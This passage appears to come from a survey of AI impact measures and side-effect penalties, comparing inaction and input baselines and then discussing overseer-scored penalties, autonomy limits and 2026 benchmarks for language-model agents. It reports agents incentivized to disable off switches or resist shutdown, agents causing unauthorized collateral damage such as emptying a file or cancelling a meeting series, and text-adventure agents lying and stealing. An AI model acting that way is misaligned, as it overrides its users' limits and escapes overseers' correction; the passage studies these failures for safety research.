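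A penalty for any change strongly discourages an agent from disabling its off switch only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues work through a case with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. With a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent compares only the next step, doing nothing is still worth 249, because it could disable the switch one step later, so the penalty for disabling it now is 1. If the agent simulates doing nothing until it shuts down, the penalty is 250.

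A penalty for any change also applies to improvements, so it doesn't measure harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job. The system should use it, but the penalty discourages this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already observed that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

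Penalizing only losses is closer to measuring harm, but the penalty tracks the agent's own loss of access to states rather than any loss of well-being. An impact measure can also count the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases 10 kilograms of oxygen and another releases 2 kilograms of poison, the controller chooses the second because it releases less waste.

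The baselines resemble the ones in theories of harm. Using the starting state as the baseline gives a historical comparison, like Zhou's account of harm. But Zhou's account also requires the event to cause the loss. The starting-state penalty lacks this requirement, so the agent is penalized for sushi that somebody else ate.

Both inaction baselines rely on counterfactual comparisons, so they have trouble with preemption. Suppose the agent smashes a vase that was two steps from falling off the belt. The vase would have broken two steps later anyway, so the agent is penalized only for breaking it slightly sooner. Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline is meant to filter out bad outcomes that the agent did not cause. It does that for the sushi, but it also filters out most of the penalty for breaking this vase, which the agent did cause. To penalize the agent in full, the measure would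 have to hold fixed the fact that the vase never reached the end of the belt, as the causal account does with the cannonball that hit Batman.

### When the damage is the task

So far the damage has been a by-product. Now suppose a user orders a robot to smash the first of the two vases, which belongs to a neighbor. An input baseline would be the world after the robot had done exactly what the user asked. The table gives the undiscounted penalty for each thing the robot might do, before multiplying by β.

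| What the robot does | Inaction baseline | Input baseline, losses only | Input baseline, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both vases alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smashes the vase it was told to smash | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Smashes both vases | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an input baseline, the robot receives no penalty for damage that the user ordered, just as a picture that matched a harmful request counted as adding no harm. The result in the last column is worse, because designers who combined an input baseline with a penalty for any change would penalize the robot for disobeying.

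The inaction baseline penalizes the damage the user ordered, but the reward for obeying may outweigh the penalty. If obeying is worth 50 points, the robot will smash the neighbor's vase unless the penalty weight β is at least 100. Designers usually set the weight low enough for the agent to do its job. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task. That is sensible when the task is harmless, but when the task is to smash a vase, this rule guarantees that the agent will smash it. The penalty still protects the second vase, since the user offers no points for breaking that one.

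The same reasoning applies to the degrading picture. Compared with inaction, making it changes the world by the same amount after either request. But degrading content increases the task reward only after the harmful request, so the penalty is more likely to prevent the picture after the mild one.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to restrain an AI even when its goal was dangerous. A large enough μ would do that, but it might also stop the AI from doing anything useful. One of their solutions is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty. They compare P(V | X, O) with P(V | ¬X, O), where O is the message the AI sends, so the baseline world contains the same message, produced at random. The penalty covers whatever else the AI does, but not the message's effects. This resembles an input baseline, except that it exempts what the AI produces rather than what the user asked for. Armstrong and Levinstein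 say that this exemption doesn't make the message safe.

A narrower exemption covers a result instead of a message. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and people later announce that it did better than all the others. A random choice would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing as well. The AI's penalty depends on the difference between the world where it gave the advice and the world where a random choice happened to succeed. The AI can therefore make us rich without penalty, but it would be penalized for taking over the stock exchange to do so.

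Their third solution uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid about to hit the Earth. Each AI supplies one coordinate, assuming the other AI is switched off. Either coordinate would be useless alone, so each AI counts as having a low impact, yet together they save the planet. This is ingenious, but the same reasoning would let two AIs do something terrible together without either being penalized, much like the mine owners who each made no difference to the worker's death. Armstrong and Levinstein do list the combined effects of several low-impact AIs among the known problems, and suggest making each AI indifferent to the others.

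### Future tasks and people's well-being

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task. Leaving out a factor for timing, the extra reward in a predictable world is

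β × Σ F(i) × γ^max(n, n′)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, n is the number of steps in which the agent could complete it, and n′ is the number that an agent which had done nothing so far would need. If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs 2 steps where the idle agent would need 5, the task contributes 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 before weighting. Being 3 steps ahead earns nothing extra. If the agent needs 8 steps, the figure falls to 0.43, and if it has broken something the task requires, to 0.

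The comparison with the idle agent prevents interference. Without it, the agent would take food away from people in case some future task needed it. In the sushi game, an agent that calculated the future tasks exactly interfered every time without the comparison and never with it. It also avoided every side effect in the games where the exact calculation was feasible. An approximate version using a small neural network was less reliable. In the hardest game, it caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

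In predictable worlds, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start. It therefore penalizes the robot for destroying the neighbor's vase, even if the user orders it to, because future tasks might involve the vase. But the penalty is the same if the vase belongs to the user, who wants it gone.

The harm-penalized utility from *Counterfactual harm* distinguishes these cases because it subtracts a person's lost well-being rather than lost options. Smashing the user's own unwanted vase does no harm, but smashing the neighbor's does, provided the designer counts the neighbor separately. The utility also doesn't penalize removing carbon dioxide. But the designer has to know what is good for everyone affected, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. *Counterfactual harm* also focuses on single actions by a single agent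 and leaves longer sequences as an extension, whereas the gridworld penalties apply at every step.

### Open difficulties

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a highway, inaction probably means a crash. Compared with a crash, little of the damage the agent does counts against it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, an agent driving on a winding road could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to work out a safe default for every task. Refusal has a similar weakness as a baseline for the man who asks about his heart medicine, since refusing may not be safe either.

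Offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions, is also an unsolved problem because it is sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the door to go to the shops should close it behind it, but an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt shouldn't put it back. The stepwise inaction baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, while a baseline of inaction from the start can encourage both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping inaction from the start and giving the task reward in every state where the vase is safe, so that the agent loses reward if it later breaks the vase. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched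 off. They prefer to use a causal model to identify the consequences of completing the task, and to forbid the agent from undoing those consequences while leaving it free to undo others.

A harder disagreement is over how to handle chance. In a chaotic world, almost any action changes the details of what happens next, so comparing it with one particular alternative future can make every action look drastic. Lindner and colleagues therefore favor Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, instead want a comparison with the particular future that would have happened. They imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. In their view, the agent shouldn't interfere when the person would knock over the vase, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when the person wouldn't.

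Suppose that in 100 visits, the agent stops the person from breaking the vase on 10 and breaks it itself on 10 others. The vase breaks 10% of the time with or without the agent, so comparing probabilities shows no impact, even though the agent changed what happened on 20 visits. Equal recovery rates hid the same kind of difference between the safe and risky medical treatments. Krakovna and colleagues' method gives a better answer here because it compares each visit with the same visit without the agent. But they admit that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, since nobody can replay a real visit.

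The designer must also choose the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that this may not be safe, because a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range on the next step and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues agree that the useful range can be very small. Turner and colleagues' experiments are mildly reassuring, but they were run in gridworlds, where only a few things can go wrong.

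### From gridworlds to language-model agents

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that these measures are impractical for advanced agents because they require a view of the state of the world, which nobody has for an agent operating on the internet. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of 99 actions carries very little risk, regulators could allow 100. This limit is much easier to check, but it treats 100 harmless searches the same as 100 deletions unless the rule also depends on what the actions are.

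Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models that score each action the agent might take. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The weight λ adjusts itself. After each step it changes by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of violations that the designer will tolerate. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01. One violation therefore cancels out nine safe steps, which is how the rate settles near one in ten. This doesn't remove the danger of turning the dial too far, since the weight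 rises only after something has gone wrong.

The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The baseline was whichever available action had the fewest ethical violations. The results are averages over ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
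| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small gain at 15% is probably due to chance, but the agent cut its violations substantially with little loss of reward. In a separate experiment, the method also limited how often a coding agent with harmful instructions got unsafe work accepted.

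The loss counts only violations beyond the minimum available, so if every option involves three violations, choosing any of them adds no loss. The penalty also keeps the absolute value from attainable utility preservation, so an action that the overseers rate as kinder than the baseline is penalized as much as one they rate as crueler by the same amount. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, where it would be unwise to wait for the first violation to learn from it.

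Other recent work tests for side effects without building a penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as any change the agent makes that the user did not authorize, apart from some bookkeeping. If the user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, the extra cancellations count. Agents caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, where the agent guessed when it should have asked a question. On unambiguous tasks, agents caused collateral damage in 4.1% of successful runs.

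*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that finish a harmless task but damage something on the way. In one case, a user wanted a script that would append one file's contents to another and could run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent prevented duplicates by emptying the first file. Across 150 tasks, leading agents did what the user asked 95% of the time but did so without causing the harm in question only 37% of the time. These results don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues altered the tasks until a weaker agent did something harmful, then kept the best examples. They do show that stronger agents often cause harm on the same tasks.

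Both tests use something like an input baseline. *VeriHarm-Bench* counts harm only if the user didn't explicitly request it, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes its measure as authorization rather than realized harm. This is reasonable in these tests, where every request is harmless, but it would be a poor way to judge an agent whose user wanted to hurt someone.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, address the older concern with irreversible actions without simulating the future. They label each tool in advance by whether it only calculates, reads information, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients will have read it. An agent must get the user's confirmation before using an irreversible tool. Small models learned this rule well for the tools they trained on, but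 it carried over only partly to new ones.

Suppose a user tells an office agent to email the degrading picture to everyone who works with the colleague. The email causes no collateral damage under the definition in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, because the user authorized it. Under Kovalenko and Redchych's rule, the agent should ask first, but a user who wants to humiliate the colleague will confirm. Overman and Bayati's penalty could stop the email if the baseline action is to send nothing, the overseers score sending the email very differently from sending nothing, and λ is already high enough.
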